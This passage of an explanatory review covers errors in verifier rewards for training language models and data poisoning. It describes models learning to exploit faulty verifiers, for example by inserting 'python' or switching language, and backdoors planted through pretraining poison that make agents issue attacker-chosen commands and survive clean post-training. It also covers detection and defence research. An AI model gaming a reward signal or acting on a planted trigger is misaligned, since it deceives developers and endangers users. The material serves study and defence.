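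Testers can also warn the model that the problem may contain irrelevant information, which removes the reason to assume that every number matters. This warning improved accuracy on GSM-IC, so some of the original errors may have come from reasonable guesses about what the question meant. The errors that remained are harder to explain this way. Users don't normally give such a warning, though, so a model that needs one is still less useful in practice.

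GSM-DC's diagrams ensure that the added text doesn't change the official answer, but they cannot guarantee that the English version of a problem is easy to follow. Its sentences do state explicitly which quantity depends on which, so it is hard to find a reasonable misreading. The objection is strongest for problems like the one about eggs, where a test should accept both answers or drop the question. It is weak for the problem about kiwis, because the question asks how many Oliver had and small ones still count.

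## Errors injected into the rewards that train language models

The experiments described so far used training examples that existed before training began. Language models also learn from their own answers. A program or another model determines which answers earn a reward, and an error in the rewards can change what the model writes next, and therefore which errors affect it later.

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly to improve language models at mathematics and programming. A verifier checks whether each answer earns the reward. For mathematics it usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and for programming it runs the code on a set of tests.

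Verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics but reject 7 to 14% of correct ones on average. For instance, a checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Tests for code more often accept wrong programs. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers, and can be led to approve empty ones.

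### How a reward becomes a training signal

The most common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

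Suppose the model writes four answers and the verifier accepts only the correct one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the verifier also accepts a wrong answer, both accepted answers have an advantage of 1, so the error rewards the wrong answer and weakens the signal for the correct one. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

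### Random errors and the factor J

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on the problem or on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but it can't control which of its correct or incorrect answers random errors affect.

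The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Let a be the false positive rate, b the false negative rate, and c the share of the model's answers to a problem that are correct. A correct answer earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The average for the group is

c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + Jc, where J = 1 − a − b.

Subtracting this average from the two rewards gives

correct answer: (1 − b) − (a + Jc) = J(1 − c)

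wrong answer: a − (a + Jc) = −Jc.

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore multiply both values by J, the same factor by which flipped labels shrink the difference between spam and harmless mail.

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. If half the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a wrong one, and 0.55 for the whole group. Correct answers are then 0.35 above the group average and wrong ones 0.35 below it, which is 70% of the 0.5 distance that a perfect verifier would give.

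Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result somewhat. In this example, the standard deviation stays at about 0.5. But if only a fifth of the answers are correct, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.47, and the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers shrinks to 59% of what it would be without errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when training repeats this update many times. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong answers to a problem changes at the rate

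dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side:

- If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. Errors slow the learning down but do not change where it ends. By the researchers' estimate, training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.
- If J is zero, the rewards contain no information, and accuracy only drifts.
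- If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than correct ones on average, and the model gets steadily worse.

However, a model that never solves a problem cannot start learning to solve it, because it has no correct answers to reinforce. Developers also often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J, so random errors can also lower the final accuracy.

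Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped test results and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
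| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction in every row. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisier runs would have caught up with the clean one.

False positives did more harm than false negatives when J was 0.3 for both. This may be because false positives make the rewards much more variable, which shrinks the expected gap in advantage. When about 13% of answers are correct, the formula gives a gap of 0.68 with only false positives and 1.56 with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for late training, but that result predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, which seems to imply that false positives do less harm.

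### Systematic errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add errors to a perfect verifier and still measure the model's true accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that accuracy would start at roughly 20% and reach about 90% with a perfect verifier.

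The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training. In the last two rows, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word, even if the sum was wrong.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
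| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in the usual formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

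Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes: delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy stays below that of the clean run for a while but ends up at a similar level. Random errors had this effect, although OLMo's accuracy of 80.0% with half of its correct answers rejected fits that definition only loosely.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, almost no answers earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

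In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of the level reached with clean rewards. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled.

In this case, accuracy fell almost to zero. The overall error rate at the start of training does not predict such a collapse. Few wrong answers contained "python" at first, so J was close to 1, and the theory of random errors would have predicted nearly normal learning.

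The researchers found another example when they narrowed the range of near misses that the verifier accepted. A verifier that accepted only near misses above the correct answer, or only those below, made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted both. But the models trained with the one-sided verifier ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because the reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

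### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

The rewarded word also changed the rest of the models' answers. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. They couldn't run the program, so the result was usually wrong.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a word or phrase t:

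C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three of the answers contain the phrase and two of those are correct, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others.

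The other factor is how often the phrase appears before training. To test both, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-token phrase that appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
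| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct answers. Once nearly every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything and accuracy stops rising. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating them instead of solving the sum. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage does little harm, apparently because correct answers spread first and crowd it out.

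This may also explain why the "python" runs failed even though correct answers earned the same reward. Early in training, only about a fifth of answers were correct, so in many groups the only rewarded answer would have been one with fake code. But the explanation for the two single words is based mainly on reading the models' answers. The researchers measured phrases because single tokens followed the pattern less consistently.

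Whether a model exploits an error also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect. The error must also be consistent. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly normal. The three outcomes did recur in a model with 32 billion parameters.

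Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually kept producing the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### The dispute over wrong answer keys

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper, had suggested that the quality of rewards hardly matters. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from wrong answer keys and 13.8 from rewarding only the format of the answer. The gains did not extend to Llama and OLMo2 models.

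Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the observed gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can reinforce a token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Training can therefore strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was reasoning in the style of computer code, and answers that used it were more often correct.

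Others doubt that this is the whole explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contaminated data, meaning the model had trained on the test problems. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi cite the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also re-examines clipping, and says that updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

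The size of the gains is also in doubt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, mentions criticism that the model's score before training should have been about 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With that higher starting score, and if the scores after training are right, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 14.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, questioned whether the answers in the wrong answer keys were actually wrong. Shao and colleagues had taken these answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B because they did not match the official ones. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the official key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same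 answer in a different form.

To clean the whole dataset, they asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong answers, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent answers that the comparison missed. They excluded 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of GPT-5's decisions found no errors.

The model trained on the remaining wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for using the required answer format. Even with only 10% of the keys wrong, scores fell by 1.5 points on average. The wrong answers were the model's own, so it could easily earn rewards by repeating its old mistakes, and its average reward in training was 149% higher than with correct keys.

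This is strong evidence that wrong answer keys are worse than correct ones. Shao and colleagues had already reported a difference of five points, and the difference was nine after the data was cleaned. Part of the original puzzle remains, because the model trained on wrong keys still did better than the untrained model when it had one attempt per problem. With several attempts it did worse, by up to 6.1%, so the training had apparently made the model more consistent but not able to solve more problems.

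Zhu and Kang also trained a model on random answer keys, and its scores were 6.7 to 27.8% lower than the untrained model's. This does not directly contradict the gain from random rewards, because Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced each answer in the key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, which almost no answer would match. J is about zero in both cases, so the theory explains neither the large gain nor the large loss.

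Shao and colleagues last revised their paper in February 2026, before Zhu and Kang published theirs, so Shao's paper contains no reply to Zhu and Kang's. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still listed the cause of the gains from spurious rewards as an open question.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's other experiment avoids the problems with Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500. It uses BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, where the wrong answer keys come from human annotators' mistakes. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 examples and another checked the corrections. They found errors in 372 of the 600, or 62%.

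They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a separate set that others had already corrected. Training on the original version lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1%. The loss was fairly small considering that most of the keys were faulty, but it affected all five models.

Zhu and Kang tested a method that corrects the training signal for a known error rate. It did not reliably help, even though they gave it the error rate, 62%. Loss correction has a similar weakness with human label errors.

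### Natural errors in test suites

Programming tests contain systematic errors that nobody injected. If a task has only three tests, a particular wrong program may pass them every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing its main predictions and thresholds before the data existed.

Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs per group. Rewards were based on the original tests in one group and on the extra tests in the other. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

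The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. The group trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The false positives had inflated the training reward without measurably reducing the models' performance on new tasks.

Some of the rewarded answers were nevertheless wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and classified about 48% as definitely wrong programs. Many of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs.

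The models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. False positives stayed at around 15% of rewarded answers throughout training, and their share did not grow when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so the tests were rewarding existing mistakes.

The contrast with "python" probably arises because one habit earned a reward on every problem in the arithmetic experiment, while a wrong program that passes three weak tests earns a reward only on its own task. The model therefore has no general trick to learn. Zhang's result is limited to short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a trick that works across tasks.

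### Errors that a model can and cannot exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the type of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors tied to particular problems, such as those from wrong answer keys and weak tests, tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. Plateaus and collapses come from false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

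One of the studies Zhu and Kang reviewed flipped the rewards for 40% of questions at random, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys repeated the model's own mistakes, so the same wrong answer earned a reward each time. This difference in the kind of error explains much of the apparent conflict between the two results, which can both be right.

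The classification does not explain every result. When the same study flipped 30% of the rewards, J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and many tested it on problems it may have memorised.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Programmers find bugs by feeding software large numbers of odd inputs, a technique called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. A program generates answers that are known to be right or wrong, and the tester counts the wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The wrong answers serve the same purpose as the known harmless emails in the spam filter test.

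Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for three kinds of task and compared each with a stricter version. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% in tool calls (structured requests from a model to other software) and 56% in programming. The stricter versions accepted none, as expected, because Ray designed them with these errors in mind.

The faulty arithmetic verifier took the first number anywhere in the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and then also requiring an exact number reduced it to zero.

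Ray also tested existing software, including Math-Verify, a widely used checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that the test counted as wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants to reward. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third program rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A low false positive rate means little unless the tester also reports how many answers the verifier could read and how many correct ones it accepted.

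In a simple simulation of training, a program that chose among fixed answer templates soon earned 97% of the possible reward from the faulty arithmetic verifier, although only 17% of its answers were correct. The simulation shows that a search guided by rewards can find the verifier's errors. Ray did not train a language model, so the simulation does not show how often a real model would find them.

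Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

Such a sample can miss behaviour that is rare at first and spreads later. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking true accuracy alongside the reward. In the "python" runs, anyone tracking only the reward would have seen excellent results while accuracy fell almost to zero.

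## Poisoned training data used to manipulate a model

People who poison training data hide their changes and choose the most harmful examples, unlike the testers who add errors to labels or rewards. Results on random errors are therefore a poor guide to how much poison a model can withstand. A good score on ordinary test data is not reassuring either, because many attacks don't lower that score.

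### Degraded models and backdoors

Some attackers only want the model to perform worse. If they mislabel enough of a spam filter's training emails, the filter makes more mistakes on ordinary mail, which its owner can detect with any clean test set. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input and then does what the attacker wants.

A backdoor trigger is a spurious cue that only the attacker knows. In the poisoned examples, the trigger appears with the attacker's chosen behaviour, much as grass appears with cows, and the model learns the connection through ordinary training. Someone who suspects that a network relies on grass can test it on an image of a cow on a beach, but the owner of a backdoored model doesn't know which cue to test. A rare trigger also never appears in the clean data, so no clean example contradicts the connection,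 as with the patterns that networks learned from one to three images.

Suppose the spam filter from the first section still classifies 96.4% of ordinary emails correctly after an attack, but lets through 190 of 200 spam emails that contain the trigger. The attack success rate is 95%, yet a test on ordinary emails shows no change. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, also measure how the model behaves when the input contains something similar to the trigger. A precise backdoor stays inactive on such inputs, so the model's owner is unlikely to discover it by accident.

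### The largest share of malicious examples a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out a limit for the worst case. Each training example has a probability β of coming from an attacker, who knows the correct rule and the learning method and can supply anything at all. The learner has to find a rule that gets less than a share e of the positive cases wrong, and less than e of the negative ones. Kearns and Li proved that no method can guarantee this unless

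β < e / (1 + e).

For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. It applies however much data and computing time the learner has.

The proof describes two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose most emails are easy to classify, but offers and invoices are not. In situation A, offers are spam and make up 5% of all spam, while invoices are harmless and make up 5% of harmless mail. In situation B, invoices are spam and offers are harmless, in the same proportions. In each case the attacker plants emails that imitate the other situation:

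| Label and situation | Easy emails | Offers | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam", A | 1,900 | 100 genuine | 100 planted |
| "Spam", B | 1,900 | 100 planted | 100 genuine |
| "Harmless", A | 1,900 | 100 planted | 100 genuine |
| "Harmless", B | 1,900 | 100 genuine | 100 planted |

In every row, 100 of the 2,100 emails (4.8%) are planted. The learner can't distinguish planted emails from genuine ones, so A and B look the same. However it classifies offers and invoices, it will misclassify 5% of the spam or 5% of the harmless mail in at least one of the two situations. Collecting more emails wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

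Random label errors are far easier to tolerate than malicious examples. With enough examples, Angluin and Laird's learner can reach any accuracy at any noise rate below one half, so it could get below 5% error with 40% of the labels wrong. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that with malicious examples, the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error. Random errors are spread over all the emails and leave the correct label in the majority for each kind, whereas an attacker can concentrate the errors on offers and invoices.

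Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can get fairly close to their limit. With enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves a target error of e whenever the malicious share is below e/4, or 1.25% for a target error of 5%.

The 4.8% limit assumes that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same email. A filter that flips a coin for every offer and invoice gets only half of them wrong, which cuts its error to 2.5%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that suitable randomisation halves the lowest error that can be guaranteed in general. By that result, a learner aiming for 5% error could tolerate about 9.1% malicious examples. But if the attacker can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace, the tolerable share falls to 2.5% for a fixed rule and 3.3% for a randomised one.

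All these limits concern errors on ordinary inputs. A backdoored filter can easily meet the 5% target if the trigger never occurs in ordinary mail. The theory therefore doesn't establish how little poison a backdoor needs, and in experiments backdoors have needed far less than 4.8%.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Large language models learn from so much public web text that nobody can check it all. In earlier experiments on poisoning this text, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters that trains on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to supply about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. On this assumption, larger models seemed harder to attack.

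Souly and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. With three runs per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

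The backdoor made a model write nonsense, which the researchers could measure straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is high when the next token is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

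Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the greater amount of clean text in their training data. The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished assistant. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

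"Near-constant" is a reasonable description, but the main experiment tried only three quantities of poisoned documents. The number needed was between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it could still have grown slowly with model size within that range. The largest model was small by 2026 standards, and both pretraining backdoors were simple. More clean pretraining gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

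### Backdoors that survive clean post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this on agents that operate a computer by typing commands (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

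The study's main measure of success is generous to the attacker. The researchers gave the model each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger 32 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also report the share of single answers that contained the command:

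| Parameters | At least one of 32 answers | Range over three runs | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The often-quoted figure of about 92% therefore doesn't mean the agent obeyed the attacker 92% of the time. If each of the middle model's answers had an independent 10.9% chance of success, about 97% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes were clustered in particular requests and training runs. The measure also counts commands the model wrote whether or not anything ran them, although a second model classified 98.5% of a sample as commands that would have worked.

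Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of answers, and models trained without poison never wrote it. The poisoned models' average scores on general benchmarks were within one point of the unpoisoned models' scores, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

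These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger. With the other kind, the largest model's success rate was 10.5% by the generous measure and 1.8% for single answers. When the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents with this weaker trigger, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the success rate by the generous measure was 1.4% in a single run. Making a model write nonsense evidently takes much less poison than planting a command that survives post-training, so 250 documents is not a general threshold.

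Larger models may not always be more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters so that they favoured one company over its competitor. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest ones kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different behaviour and somewhat larger models. A general preference between companies may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger, but neither study tested this.

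Attackers can also poison the preference data that developers use in post-training. In this data, people or programs mark which of two answers is better. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, used an existing attack to poison 10% of a preference dataset. Its success rate ranged from 1.3% to 48.9%, depending on the model, the target and the sampling settings. Anyone can publish poisoned text on the web, but this attack requires access to data that developers usually collect privately.

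### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people poison data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. Nightshade, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes subtle changes to artists' images so that image generators trained on them learn wrong associations. Ghitu and Wicker cite the developers' finding that fewer than 100 poisoned samples can degrade a model's outputs. This experimental result does not show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator. Showing that would require comparing the generator with a version trained without the altered images, which normally only the company that owns it could do.

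*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project started in January 2026 whose organisers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to include hidden links to a practically endless supply of faulty code, hoping that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. Landymore did not report any effect on a model, and wrote that it remained to be seen how many sites would take part and whether companies could easily filter the code out.

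The finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents is weak evidence that Poison Fountain will work. Those 250 documents taught models to respond to a trigger, and nothing in the clean data contradicted that response. Faulty code without a trigger is contradicted by all the correct code in the training data, so its effect probably depends much more on its share of the total.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a data-poisoning Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a case in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search assistant can repeat a false claim from a page it has just retrieved, so this case doesn't show that a model learned from poisoned training data.

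### Provenance and filtering

The most direct defence is to keep poison out of the training data. Developers can record where each document came from, prefer sources they trust and give less weight to anonymous text. This removes some of the variety that makes web text useful. Trusted sources aren't completely safe either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

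Developers also filter web text for quality, and Graf and colleagues measured how much poison this removes. They simulated the attack on saved copies of web pages by replacing public comments with poisoned text. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the poisoned text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page will reach the training data.

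That rate is low, but the filters were not detecting the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate (7.2%, not a significant difference), so most of the poisoned pages probably failed for reasons unrelated to the attack. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed the more unnatural kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose.

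A filter has to catch nearly all poisoned documents if their number matters more than their share. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that removes 95%, the remaining 500 are twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to remove more than 99%, and a filter that strict would probably also discard a lot of harmless text.

### Tests for hidden behaviour

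A developer or customer can also examine the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to measure how well this works. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version for comparison.

Three methods that search for inputs that cause the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger. They found other inputs that made the model misbehave, of a kind that also works on models without a backdoor. A much simpler method found the trigger in every case where the backdoor was effective. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed.

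However, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates, so the experiment shows that a defender can recognise a trigger but not whether a defender can find one. Even two-token combinations of the same candidates would number 576 million. Some of the backdoors had no fixed trigger word and responded to the topic of the conversation. Poisoned examples also made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most of the models, and a backdoor from a much smaller share might be harder to detect. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor, although they found that poisoning often made models easier to manipulate in general, which could serve as a warning sign.

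Other tests try to draw out what the model learned. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, repeatedly gave a model its own output as the next input, so that the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, and 92.0% of the alarms were correct. A single starting prompt found a backdoor only 19.2% of the time, so the method needs many prompts. It missed one of the six models even with 20 prompts, although at least one prompt would succeed 98.6% of the time if each had an independent 19.2% chance. This suggests that some backdoors are much harder to expose than others.

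Sampling text without a prompt was less productive in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Only one of 512 outputs from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor, and a defender who didn't already know what to look for could easily have overlooked that output.

Defenders may also be able to find a trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) analysed the weights of two small models and identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed on eight models trained with an added penalty. Their weights still contained signs of the trigger, but the trigger no longer ranked first overall. An attacker who knows how a scan works may be able to train a model that passes it.

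Because none of these tests is reliable, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. A developer can limit what the agent may access, or require a person to approve risky commands. These safeguards work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, but they make the agent slower to use and offer less protection against subtle harm, such as a security flaw hidden in otherwise good code.

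### Voting among separately trained models

All of these defences can fail against a new attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

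The part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. If the program assigned examples in order, inserting one could shift all the later examples into different parts and affect every model. Levine and Feizi calculated each image's part from the sum of its pixel values. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that training on unchanged data would produce an identical model.

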